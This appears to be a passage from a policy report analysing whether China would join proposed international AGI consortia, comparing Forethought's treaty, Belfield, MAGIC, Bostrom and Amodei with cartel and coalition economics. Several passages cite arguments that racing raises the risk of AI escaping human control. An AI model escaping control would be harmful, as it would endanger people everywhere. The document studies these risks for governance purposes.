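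American allies cooperate on AI supply chains through groups such as the US-led Pax Silica, but the nearest thing to a joint AI project is European. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. They plan a non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion in initial funding, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have committed €800 million over five years. The governments plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year (GPUs are the chips that train AI models). The European Future AI Lab should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

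The consortium's computing power would be modest. A hundred million GPU hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If those chips matched Nvidia's H100 and ran at 40% of its top speed, they would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations a year. That would be enough to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, about seven times, based on the estimate for that model in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

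The lab doesn't fit the premise very well either. It would pool money, chips and researchers, but its founders have promised open science, so outsiders could read much of what it discovers. No government has agreed to stop anything, either. The founders also want to rely less on both American and Chinese AI providers, and some US allies may not want to pool their efforts under Washington.

### Who would run "Intelsat for AGI"

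Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the most detailed plan for an AGI consortium in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which includes a draft treaty in plain English. The plan calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its author expects to be wrong about many specifics, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the work as unfinished research that the group does not plan to pursue further. But few other proposals are specific enough to work out what China would get.

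The consortium would have nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. The founders would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would happen otherwise. The consortium would own the resulting models.

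Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt each model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and give every founder a part. Decrypting them would then require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

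These arrangements are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once it has AGI. China would have no part in them. Forethought wants China to join but assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. This would leave China the least protected against an American takeover, which it perhaps has more reason to fear than any other government does.

The plan divides the equity as follows:

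| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares and half by population | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other governments, companies and individuals | 23% |

Voting power is proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals get no votes. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include the choice of AI company, limits on the values and rules that the company trains into the AI, the deployment of a model, the release of its weights and changes to the treaty.

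The founders together hold 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so the other members, with 33%, could not block one even if they all voted together. If China bought the entire 23% on sale and added its share of the reserved equity, a little under 1%, it would still have less than a quarter of the votes. The consortium would therefore give China less say than the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it joined in 2004 and where it can block any decision by itself.

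China's votes might still be useful when the founders disagreed. If Germany and Japan opposed the release of a model, for example, the United States would need votes from outside the founding group to reach two-thirds, and China could ask for something in return for its votes. The United States would still need five other founders on its side.

The draft treaty omits the founders' separate vote, which could let the United States take every major decision alone. This would happen if companies bought the whole 23% and the two-thirds rule counted only voting equity, because the United States would then have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. Forethought presumably doesn't intend this, since the two-thirds rule is there to constrain Washington, but a Chinese negotiator would probably notice it.

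Admission would be easier than in the supplier regimes. A single NSG member can block an applicant, whereas excluding a country that accepts the consortium's rules and is willing to invest would be a major decision. China could be fairly confident of getting in unless the founders united against it.

### What China would have to stop

Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) without the project's approval. Belfield estimates that this is about fifty times what GPT-4 needed. A country that got approval would also have to accept oversight to verify that its model could not do much to automate AI research, since such automation could make AI progress self-reinforcing. The project could change the limit as training methods improved.

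The same limit applies to countries that stay outside but want to be "in good standing". So China could join, stay out but stop frontier training, or stay out and continue it.

If China carried on, members would end all AI-related trade with it and try to get other countries in the chip supply chain to stop supplying it.

If China stayed out of the project but stopped its own AGI development, it could pay to use some of the project's models over the internet and trade in AI products. It would receive a small share of the equity and profits, and a "fair share" of any resources that AI makes newly valuable. Members would promise not to use AI to violate China's sovereignty. Forethought proposes these terms to give outsiders less reason to race, steal model weights or threaten the project.

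By joining, China would gain the right to buy more equity, with the votes that come with it, and permission to buy the best chips. The chips are probably the most valuable of these. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic, reports that leading Chinese labs name a shortage of computing power as a main constraint on their progress. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips supply 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia's in 2026. Anthropic competes with those labs and wants tighter export controls, but the labs' own complaints support its account of the shortage. China could not use the chips to train frontier models, which is what its labs most want to do. It could use them to run existing models for its own companies and public, and to train smaller models.

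Most of the benefits therefore depend on good standing, which a country gets by giving up frontier training. Membership adds chips and votes, and requires little more from a country in good standing than money. If China were ever willing to accept the limit on training, it would also have fairly good reasons to join.

China might doubt that it could keep its good standing. To qualify, a country must also refrain from cyberattacks and other aggressive action against members, and Anthropic already accuses Beijing of hacking governments and companies across the world. The founders could decide whether an outsider is in good standing without any other votes, because this counts as a major decision. Enforcement is also a major decision, so if the United States broke the promise to respect China's sovereignty, China would have to complain to a body in which the United States held most of the votes.

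Forethought says openly that Washington might agree because the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly that it largely controls, while allies contributed money, talent and secure supplies of chips. This is a sensible way to recruit Washington, but Beijing would read it too and could become less willing to join.

### The place of Taiwan

Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make China more likely to join, even though TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's leading chips, matters more to AI than almost any company in the founding countries. Taiwan could still apply as a non-founding member, and the draft treaty invites it under the name "Chinese Taipei", which Taiwan also uses at the Olympics.

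Excluding Taiwan from the founding group is the only term in the plan designed specifically for China. The project would depend on Taiwan's chips, but Taiwan would have no founder's share, no kill switch and no part of the weights. Taiwan might ask why it should support an arrangement that excluded it to please a government that claims its territory.

The concession removes one reason for China to refuse, since Beijing objects to Taiwan joining international bodies as a state. But it gives China no capability, and the demand that China stop frontier training remains. Belfield, who doesn't want China in his consortium, counts Taiwan among the allies that would take part.

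### How other proposals treat China

Belfield proposes a US-led partnership between governments and companies to build frontier AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single developer for the whole world. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving development to companies and letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in them. Most recently, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries (*Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026).

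| Proposal | What is pooled | Who controls it | What participants must stop | China inside | China outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Money, computing power, talent, weights | The United States, with other founders on major decisions | Frontier training without approval | Equity, some votes, the best chips | Limited benefits if it stops frontier training, no AI trade if it doesn't |
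| Belfield | Money, chips, talent, data, energy | The United States, with allies and companies | Separate frontier projects, in a late phase | Not offered | Chips under a separate agreement, if it accepts safeguards |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Experts, computing power, funding | The signatory states | All advanced AI development elsewhere | Possible co-leader, with a share of the benefits | Export controls on chips |
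| Bostrom | Investors' money | Shareholders, under the host country's laws | Nothing | Profits and some votes | Its own projects, under existing chip controls |
| Amodei | Chips, chipmaking equipment, defence work | Each government separately | Chip sales to adversaries, AI-powered repression | Full sharing, if it meets the coalition's standards | No chips |

Belfield's partnership fits premise 3 best. He models it on the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and allies such as Britain, Canada and Norway share the costs. Partners in that programme fall into three tiers, which reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and when they get their aircraft. He thinks the common call for a "CERN for AI" draws a misleading comparison with the European physics laboratory, because particle physics has little military use, while frontier AI has a great deal and partners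 could steal the models. He concludes that a joint project between the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable".

He also scores an allied project against a private one and a purely American one. The allied project scores best on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, and worst on feasibility. The table has no column for a project that includes China, so the scores don't show whether admitting China would make the project more or less peaceful.

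Belfield's offer to outsiders comes through a separate institution, his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, under which a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency certified its rules for frontier AI. In principle China could qualify, since certification depends on whether a country regulates its AI developers, not whether it is an ally. But he builds the agreement on today's export controls, and his example of a smuggled chip is one taken to China. The last phase of his plan for the partnership, "Agreements with adversaries", comes after the allies have merged their remaining projects into one, so China would be negotiating with a bloc that had already formed.

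MAGIC contradicts premise 3, at least on paper. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could champion it together, and they want early, credible commitments that every other country may take part. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Signatories would share its scientific and economic gains, even if only some of them had access to the research for security reasons.

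They do not discuss whether any of this is politically feasible. They imagine it might begin with national bans in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced AI development, which could then grow into a treaty. China might therefore be invited after others had designed the institution, much as it was with the supplier regimes.

Bostrom's model would require the least of China. Foreign governments, including strategic rivals, could buy shares in the leading AGI company, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. He hopes a stake in the profits would make rivals less resentful and a little less eager to race. The United States would promise not to nationalise the company, but would keep its chip export controls and its power to restrict what the company sold abroad.

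A large stake might carry very little control. Bostrom gives the example of three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and suggests restricting the two stronger classes to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Suppose 99% of the company's shares had one vote each and 1% had 1,000. A country that held a fifth of all the shares, all with one vote each, would then have less than 2% of the votes.

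Shareholders would not automatically get to use the AI either. Bostrom thinks the United States might limit sales of the best systems on security grounds, and that China might keep its own projects going for fear of this. He accepts that shares are "certainly not enough" at present to make rivals abandon their efforts, though they might make those efforts less urgent or smaller. China could take the shares and keep its labs, so it would have little reason to refuse, but the United States would get much less from the deal.

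### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's coalition would leave AI development to companies instead of building AGI jointly, and each government would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Members would coordinate safety rules, share the economic benefits of AI, and defend one another with AI-run cyberdefences, drones and intelligence.

The consortium would be partly a supplier regime, because members would agree not to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to adversaries. Unlike the NSG, it would share those goods freely among members and aim, among other things, to put democracies in a position to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remain committed to repression. Anthropic's policy paper aims more specifically for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China in frontier capabilities. The company supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thinks they will go best if the United States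 has a large advantage.

China could eventually join. Amodei would start with democracies, then admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet the coalition's standards, and ideally include the whole world. China could keep its frontier labs, but it would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for the United States, including a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and limits on mass surveillance.

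The Communist Party might find this harder to accept than a limit on training. Anthropic's paper describes facial recognition and the mass collection of biometric data in Xinjiang as tools of party control, and the party is unlikely to give them up in exchange for chips. Neither supplier regime asked China to change how it governed its own people. So although the coalition is open to new members, its entry terms would probably exclude the present Chinese government.

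Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) that a closed coalition is the wrong design for managing global risks. An engineered pathogen or an AI that escapes control would threaten members and non-members alike. A coalition can't inspect countries outside it, and those countries have no reason to regard rules they didn't help write as legitimate. Governments designed the NPT and the IAEA's inspections for rivals as well as friends, and Ryan wants the United Nations to start work on something similar for AI.

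Ryan makes a good point about inspection. Denying China chips might slow its labs, but it would not give anyone a right to inspect them, and it could make Beijing less willing to allow inspections. The nuclear comparison helps his case less. China took more than twenty years to join the NPT, even though the treaty let it keep its weapons and did not require it to accept inspections of the programme that made them. Ryan accepts that verification is difficult, and recalls that the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001, but he thinks this is a reason to begin early. He does not explain what would persuade China or the United States to open its most advanced AI labs to a UN body.

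### Why a monopoly would also require restraint

Forethought's consortium and MAGIC would combine the two things that Premise 3 contrasts, gathering capability and giving something up. Each is meant to be the only developer of AGI, because a developer without competitors can slow down without falling behind when the technology looks dangerous. That monopoly requires everyone else to stop developing AGI, including the members' own companies unless the project hires or licenses them.

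China would have to give up much more to join a monopoly consortium than it did to join the NSG. The NSG restricted China's nuclear exports, but it exempted existing contracts with Pakistan and did not restrict China's own reactors or nuclear weapons. A monopoly consortium would restrict what China could build for itself, and Forethought's draft treaty has no exemption for training programmes already under way. The consortium would also have to verify compliance, whereas the NSG has no formal means of enforcing its guidelines.

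The sacrifice would also be harder to reverse. An exporter can resume its sales, as Russia did with reactor fuel for India, but a country that stopped training frontier models for two years could fall far behind any that continued. Anthropic argues that a lead in computing power compounds, since labs use it to run more experiments and increasingly use their best models to help build the next ones. China would be giving up an expensive programme that is not far from the frontier. Anthropic estimates that the leading American systems are at least several months ahead of China's, and notes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips.

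The missile regime is a closer precedent than the NSG, since the United States pressed some applicants to give up their missile or launcher programmes. Under the NPT, most countries also promised never to build nuclear weapons. But China has never given up either, as a recognised nuclear power with its own missiles. A monopoly consortium would ask it to accept the position of a non-nuclear state under the NPT.

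The founders would accept the same limit on paper. American companies could not train frontier models outside the project either, and Forethought treats this as a real constraint on Washington. But the United States would exchange its national effort for 52% of a larger one, with half of the computing power on its own soil, while China would receive only a minority holding for giving up its own effort. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not agree to slow AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, and Forethought's equity table would do roughly that. The draft treaty is interim and would be replaced within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. China could hope for better terms then, but the founders might already have had AGI for several years.

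The proposals that would restrict China's frontier training less would also achieve less. Bostrom and Amodei would let China keep its labs, so neither proposal would end the competition between the two countries. That competition matters more if the leading developers want to slow down, because a company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei (2026) now argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models.

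China would find the ban on its own frontier training the hardest part of a monopoly consortium to accept. The pooled capability would be part of what it got in exchange.

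## Who gains when a rival joins

According to Premise 4, a rival has no reason to join a club that concentrates capability among its members. But the rival's entry also depends on the members, whose incentive may be quite different. Their incentive to admit the rival is what they gain from its entry minus what they lose from it. If this and the rival's incentive to join are both positive, the rival can enter without further bargaining. If only one is positive, the side that gains may be able to persuade the other with a side payment.

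Economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly for companies. Their models leave out much of the politics, but they help show when members welcome an outsider and when an outsider wants to join.

### Cartels and lobbies

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson divided groups into inclusive and exclusive ones. *Type of Goods and Collective Action* explains that he made radically different predictions about the two. A lobby for lower taxes is inclusive. A new member helps pay for the campaign, and the others get the same tax cut however many people share it, so the lobby recruits as widely as it can. Companies that work together to keep the price of their product high form an exclusive group. Customers will buy only so much at the higher price, so a newcomer's sales reduce those of existing members by the same amount.

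Whether a group is exclusive or inclusive depends on its goal rather than its members. The same companies can be an exclusive group when they fix prices and an inclusive one when they lobby for a tariff.

A cartel also has to worry about companies that stay outside it. Suppose nine of ten producers cut their output to raise the price. The tenth gets the higher price without cutting its own output, and it can expand to take the customers the others have given up. Olson concluded that a cartel wants as few companies in its market as possible but needs every one that remains to take part. The last holdout can therefore demand much of the gain in return for joining.

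Supplier regimes have the same trouble with outsiders, although their main purpose is security. If the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuse to sell a country a reactor and an outside supplier sells it one, the members have lost the sale and the country still has its reactor. They cannot remove the outsider from the market, so they have good reason to bring it into the group. The resulting safety is an inclusive benefit, because a new member doesn't leave less of it for the others.

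Olson noted that a social club that confers status by being exclusive resembles a cartel, because newcomers reduce the benefit to existing members. A supplier regime that admits everyone may therefore become more useful but less prestigious.

Members of a capability-pooling club benefit from their lead over everyone outside it. Admitting a rival would end that lead, at least over the rival, so they have a reason to keep it out. They also have less need to admit it than a cartel would, because they could build their system without its cooperation.

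That changes if the members want a monopoly on frontier training so that they can slow down for safety. They would then need China to join about as much as a cartel needs the last producer outside it, and China could demand a lot in return.

### What a coalition does to outsiders

Currarini (2002), in *Stable Organizations with Externalities*, credits Sang-Seung Yi with showing in 1997 and 2000 that it matters a great deal whether a coalition helps or harms outsiders. Outsiders benefit when other companies restrict output or other countries pay for a public good, but suffer when other countries form a trade area that gives its members better terms.

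According to Eyckmans and Finus (2009), studies show that benefits to outsiders encourage free-riding and lead to small coalitions, while harm to outsiders encourages cooperation and leads to large ones. A restraint regime that leaves profitable sales to outsiders resembles the output cartel, and a capability pool that weakens outsiders resembles the trade area. By this reasoning, a rival should be more eager to join the pool than the regime, which is nearly the opposite of premise 4.

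However, this reasoning assumes that outsiders can join if they want to. *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi, 1998) shows how much that assumption matters. In its model, identical companies each start with one unit of a useful asset, such as technical knowledge. Members of a joint venture share their assets, so each company in a five-member venture can use five units and produce more cheaply than a company on its own. All the companies, inside and outside the venture, then compete in the same market.

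Every company ends up in a single venture if anyone may join, but often not if the existing members must agree to each entry. A newcomer gains the use of the whole pool, while the members gain only one more unit and face a much stronger competitor.

Yi gives a formula for the simplest version, with straight-line demand and costs that fall steadily as the pool grows. Suppose nine of ten companies belong to a venture, and the highest price any customer would pay is 100 more than the unit cost of a company with no assets. Each member then earns a profit of about 113, and the outsider earns about 7. If the outsider joins, all ten earn 100. The newcomer gains 93, but the nine members lose 118 between them, so it could not fully compensate them even by giving them its entire gain.

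Total profit falls because ten equally strong competitors push the price down. Customers gain from the lower price, but they have no part in the bargain. Side payments do sometimes work in Yi's model. With four companies and the same demand, the outsider would gain about 72 by joining and the three members would lose about 25 in total, so the outsider could easily compensate them.

Unlike companies selling the same product, the members of an AGI consortium would value their lead for military and political reasons as well as commercial ones. A rival admitted with full rights could use everything the members had built, while the members would gain only what the rival brought. This helps explain why they might refuse to admit a rival even if it had a lot to contribute.

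Open membership does not always lead everyone to join the same group. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) shows that this outcome depends on the companies being alike. When the companies and the groups are identical, a company always does better by leaving its group for another that is at least as large, so all the companies end up together. Belleflamme instead lets some companies benefit more than others from belonging to a group.

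In one of Belleflamme's examples, three companies form a group and a fourth is alone. If the fourth joined, its costs would fall by 3, while the other three companies' costs would fall by 3, 5 and 6. Joining would cut its costs but weaken its position against its competitors, so it stays out, although nobody is stopping it. When Belleflamme slightly lowers one company's benefit, no grouping is stable, because there is always a company that wants to move.

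This makes a reasonable case for premise 4. If American companies could use a shared AI better than Chinese companies could, perhaps because they had more computing power to run it, joining might weaken China's position relative to the members, even on equal terms. The case assumes that China cares about this as well as about what the AI could do for it, which seems likely.

Leaks would weaken both incentives. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* finds that when much of a group's research benefits outsiders, they free-ride, and the group rarely includes everyone even though full membership would be best for society. China would have less reason to join a consortium that published its research or whose models it could steal, but the members would have less reason to keep China out because the lead they were protecting would be smaller.

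Strict entry rules can help sustain agreements that benefit outsiders. Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, compare six sets of rules for forming such agreements. They find that agreements are easier to sustain when members control entry and when forming a group requires more consensus. The consensus rule in the supplier regimes, which has often frustrated applicants, may therefore have some advantages.

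### A worked example

Some invented numbers make it easier to compare the two incentives. They are not estimates, and only their signs and relative sizes matter.

Suppose the members of a restraint regime have renounced some sales of dangerous technology, and a rival supplier makes those sales instead. The rival earns 8 from them, but they also spread weapons, which does 3 in harm to the rival and 6 to the members. If the rival joins and stops selling, it loses 8 in earnings and avoids 3 in harm, so joining leaves it 5 worse off and the members 6 better off. The members could offer a side payment between 5 and 6, which would make both sides better off.

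Now suppose the members pool their capability instead, and this gives them a lead worth 8 to them and minus 8 to the rival. They offer the rival equal rights. If the rival joins, it avoids the loss of 8 and gets the use of the system, which is worth 5 to it, so it gains 13. The members lose their lead of 8 but gain the rival's contribution and an end to the race, together worth 5, so admitting the rival leaves them 3 worse off.

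The members might prefer to offer a subordinate membership that preserves their lead. The rival would have to close its own AI programme, worth 10 to it, in return for access worth 5. It would lose 5, so it would refuse. If the rival's contribution and the end of the race were still worth 5 to the members, they could offer it at most 5 in compensation, which would leave neither side better off.

| Club | Rival's gain from entry | Members' gain from entry | Likely result |
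|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint regime | −5 | +6 | The rival joins for a payment between 5 and 6 |
| Pool with equal rights | +13 | −3 | The rival wants to join and the members refuse |
| Pool with subordinate membership | −5 | +5 | The members offer and the rival refuses |
| Pool with equal rights, if the rival's contribution and an end to the race are worth 10 | +13 | +2 | Both sides agree |

Premise 4 is true of subordinate membership, but it gives the wrong reason for the failure of the pool with equal rights. In that case, pooling has made China keener to join, because it is losing so much outside, but the members no longer want to admit it. China is outside the consortium in both cases, so an observer might conclude that it didn't want to join.

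### Why the rival could not simply pay to enter

In the pool with equal rights, the rival gains 13 and the members lose 3. If the rival paid the members anything between 3 and 13, both sides would be better off, so it is not obvious why they shouldn't agree on a payment. With a payment of 8, for example, each side would gain a net 5.

But once inside, the rival would have little reason to pay. It would already have the system, the members would have lost their lead, and the rival could keep the full 13 by breaking its promise. The members can foresee this, so they refuse. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2004) describes how bargains fail this way even when both sides know everything relevant about each other, because one of them cannot commit to carrying out the agreement.

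The rival could pay in advance, but then it would have to trust the members. They could take the money and delay its entry, or give it an older model and keep the best one. A court can settle such a dispute between two companies, but nobody could reliably make the United States or China comply, especially after one of them had gained a large military advantage.

Subordinate membership has the same problem in reverse. The rival must close its programme now in return for a share of benefits later, when it will be weaker and the members stronger. Similarly, Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a rising state cannot credibly promise to treat a declining one well after becoming dominant, so the declining state may prefer to fight early. His later article, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), models two states that could save money by arming less,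 but only up to a point, because each needs enough arms to make an attack on it unattractive.

A restraint regime can avoid much of this because both sides can carry out their promises a little at a time. If a supplier resumes forbidden sales, the other side can stop providing what it promised in return. The bargains over Chinese missile exports and American satellite launches didn't work very well, but each side could respond to what the other did, and neither had risked everything on one exchange.

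Access to an AI system can also be gradual, if members use it remotely and the consortium can cut them off. Equal rights would presumably include more than remote access, such as copies of the models or a place for Chinese researchers in the laboratory. If the consortium later expelled China, those researchers would still have the knowledge they had gained.

An agreement can be harder to reach if it will last a long time. If the first treaty would fix each country's share of AGI for decades, each has good reason to hold out for better terms, even though both lose something by waiting. China might also expect to get better terms as its models improve.

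### Relative gains

So far the example has mostly assumed that each side cares about its own gains and losses. International relations scholars have long debated whether states also care how much their partners gain. The debate began with a disagreement about whether international institutions can do much to help states cooperate. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that liberal scholars had misunderstood why cooperation is difficult without a government above states. On the realist view, a state may turn down a deal that benefits it because it fears that a partner who gains more today may be more dangerous tomorrow.

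Suppose each side in the restraint regime example counts half of the other's gain as a loss to itself. The rival would then want a payment of at least 5.33 instead of 5, and the members would pay at most 5.67 instead of 6. A deal is still possible, but the range of acceptable payments is only a third as wide. If each side counted all of the other's gain as a loss, only a payment of exactly 5.5 would be acceptable, and neither side would have any particular reason to agree to it.

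For the pool, the lead of 8 is already a relative gain and shouldn't be counted twice. In the last row of the table, admitting the rival gains the members 2, and the rival gets an additional benefit of 5 from using the system. If the members count two-fifths of that benefit as a loss to themselves, their gain disappears. A fairly mild concern about relative gains would therefore make them refuse.

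*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a scholar's blog post, argues that the contrast between absolute and relative gains confuses more than it clarifies. Its example is a dispute between China and India in which one side keeps what it has and the other gets less than it wanted. The post argues that dividing a good is always a matter of relative gains, even if goodwill follows. A technological lead is this sort of good, because two countries can both have excellent AI but cannot both be ahead.

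Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states. He finds they matter much less when there are more than two states, and even less when the states' ordinary interests do not already put them in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Part of the intuition is that a state making a deal with one rival can gain ground on all the others.

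This offers only limited reassurance for an AGI consortium. Only the United States and China have companies near the frontier on a large scale, and for the United States, gaining ground on Canada would do little to offset losing it to China. Snidal himself acknowledges that relative gains may affect patterns of cooperation when a small number of states are central. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, also disputes the general result, arguing that it depends on two inaccurate assumptions.

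Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, shows that a concern for relative gains can come from the constraints states face. This seems more useful here than the usual earlier explanation of the disagreement, which assumed that states want different things. The same government might ignore a partner's larger gain in one situation and worry about it in another, depending on what the partner could do with that gain, such as use it in a war.

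That fits Washington's readiness to offer China reactors while guarding rocket technology. The United States' willingness to share AI might similarly depend on how easily China could use what it received to build weapons or better AI of its own. Granting remote access to a medical model would be much easier than sharing the weights of a general-purpose one.

The debate ended in disagreement. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and that Powell had ignored other reasons why states might care about relative gains. Snidal answered with another proof that did not need the disputed assumptions. None of the three denied that relative gains sometimes matter, and they are about as likely to matter in a race between two leading powers for a technology with military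 uses as in any other case.

### When staying out gets worse

A club can make outsiders worse off just by existing, which Premise 4 also overlooks by assuming that a rival can refuse to join and carry on as before. Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* that states sometimes join international arrangements that leave them worse off than they were before the arrangements were proposed, because the states that benefit would go ahead anyway and being left out would be worse still. He calls the ability to proceed without the others "go-it-alone power" and applies the idea to European monetary union and to NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico.

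In the worked example, the rival refused subordinate membership because its own programme was worth 10. Suppose instead that the programme were worth only 3, so that the rival had 3 before the club existed. Once the members take their lead, the rival is at minus 5 if it stays outside. If it joins, it gives up the programme worth 3 and gains access worth 5, which puts it at minus 3. It should therefore join, even though it is 6 worse off than before the club existed.

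This is a real objection to premise 4, and it shows how much the outcome depends on the outside option. Restricting chip exports and ending AI trade with countries that refuse would both make China's own programme less valuable. If its value fell far enough, China might accept terms it would now reject. In the example, the turning point is a programme value of 5, the same as the value of the access that membership offers.

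It is unclear whether China is near such a point. It has strong AI companies and a large domestic market. Export restrictions also give its government a reason to spend more on its own chips, so they could strengthen the programme they are meant to weaken.

Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, praises Gruber's insight into why states join institutions when concern for the balance of power would suggest otherwise, but disagrees with him about why balancing has declined and institutions have multiplied. The disagreement matters here because a state facing a stronger club can build a rival one instead of joining. China may be able to organise an alternative to American AI, an option Mexico hardly had with the American market.

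Currarini's work suggests why a member that joined under pressure might stay. When a coalition harms outsiders, leaving is unattractive if the remaining members would stick together, because the departing member would face a united group. Leaving becomes more attractive if it would cause the group to break up. China would therefore have more reason to stay in a consortium that could clearly manage without it, and such a consortium would also need to offer it the least.

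In a model by Stone and two colleagues, a large leading state forms a narrow coalition whose members contribute heavily, while a smaller leader forms a broader one whose members contribute less. If the same holds for AI, the United States would prefer a few committed allies while its advantage was large and might become more interested in including China as that advantage shrank. But a stronger China would also have better alternatives to joining.

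### Whether racing harms the leader too

In the last row of the table, the members value the rival's contribution and an end to the race at 10 instead of 5. This turns their loss of 3 into a gain of 2, so whether they gain when the rival joins depends a good deal on how bad the race is for the country that is winning it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be disastrous if two assumptions hold. They attribute these assumptions to supporters of a race and do not defend them. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

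The first danger is war. If superintelligence could defeat China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would see an American project to build it as a threat to China's survival and might attack the data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. It might use a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, hoping to avoid escalation. In one war game about an AI race, the countries that were behind regularly resorted to military conflict, although this shows only that the players found such conflict plausible.

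The United States gains little by racing if China can keep up by stealing its research, but China has more reason to attack if it can't. Katzke and Futerman think China might not attack if it believed it could win the race, but then the two countries would have to be very close, and neither would have time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to make it more likely that people lose control of the AI. An advantage big enough to overwhelm every other military would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop methods of control or check that they still worked. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but argue that it is both more likely and more harmful if the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct.

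Even an AI that stayed under control could damage the country that built it. The company, project leader or part of the government that commanded it would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over China, which would make a coup much easier. This is a serious objection to an American project, since many people support one in order to defend democracy.

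Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather refrain if the other does and will race only if it expects the other to race. The payoffs for one state look like this:

| | The other refrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It refrains | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

The paper's table has the 0 and the 2 the other way round, which must be a mistake. With those figures, a state would do better to refrain even when the other was racing, which contradicts the paper's description.

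With the corrected payoffs, a state should refrain if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine. This is why they claim that inspections don't need to be perfect. They think no commitment could change what states want when their survival is at stake, but verification could reassure each state that the other was refraining. They expect the very large data centres needed for superintelligence to be hard to hide, though they accept that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could make hiding easier.

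The numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a secure lead were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that the other was refraining for restraint to be the better choice. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the other did, turning the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

Supporters of a race do think a lead is worth that much. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects superintelligence to bring an advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Amodei argued in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve military superiority. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. On this view, a secure lead protects democracies from an authoritarian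 victory and could give the leader time to make its systems safe. An agreement might give up that lead in exchange for a promise China could break.

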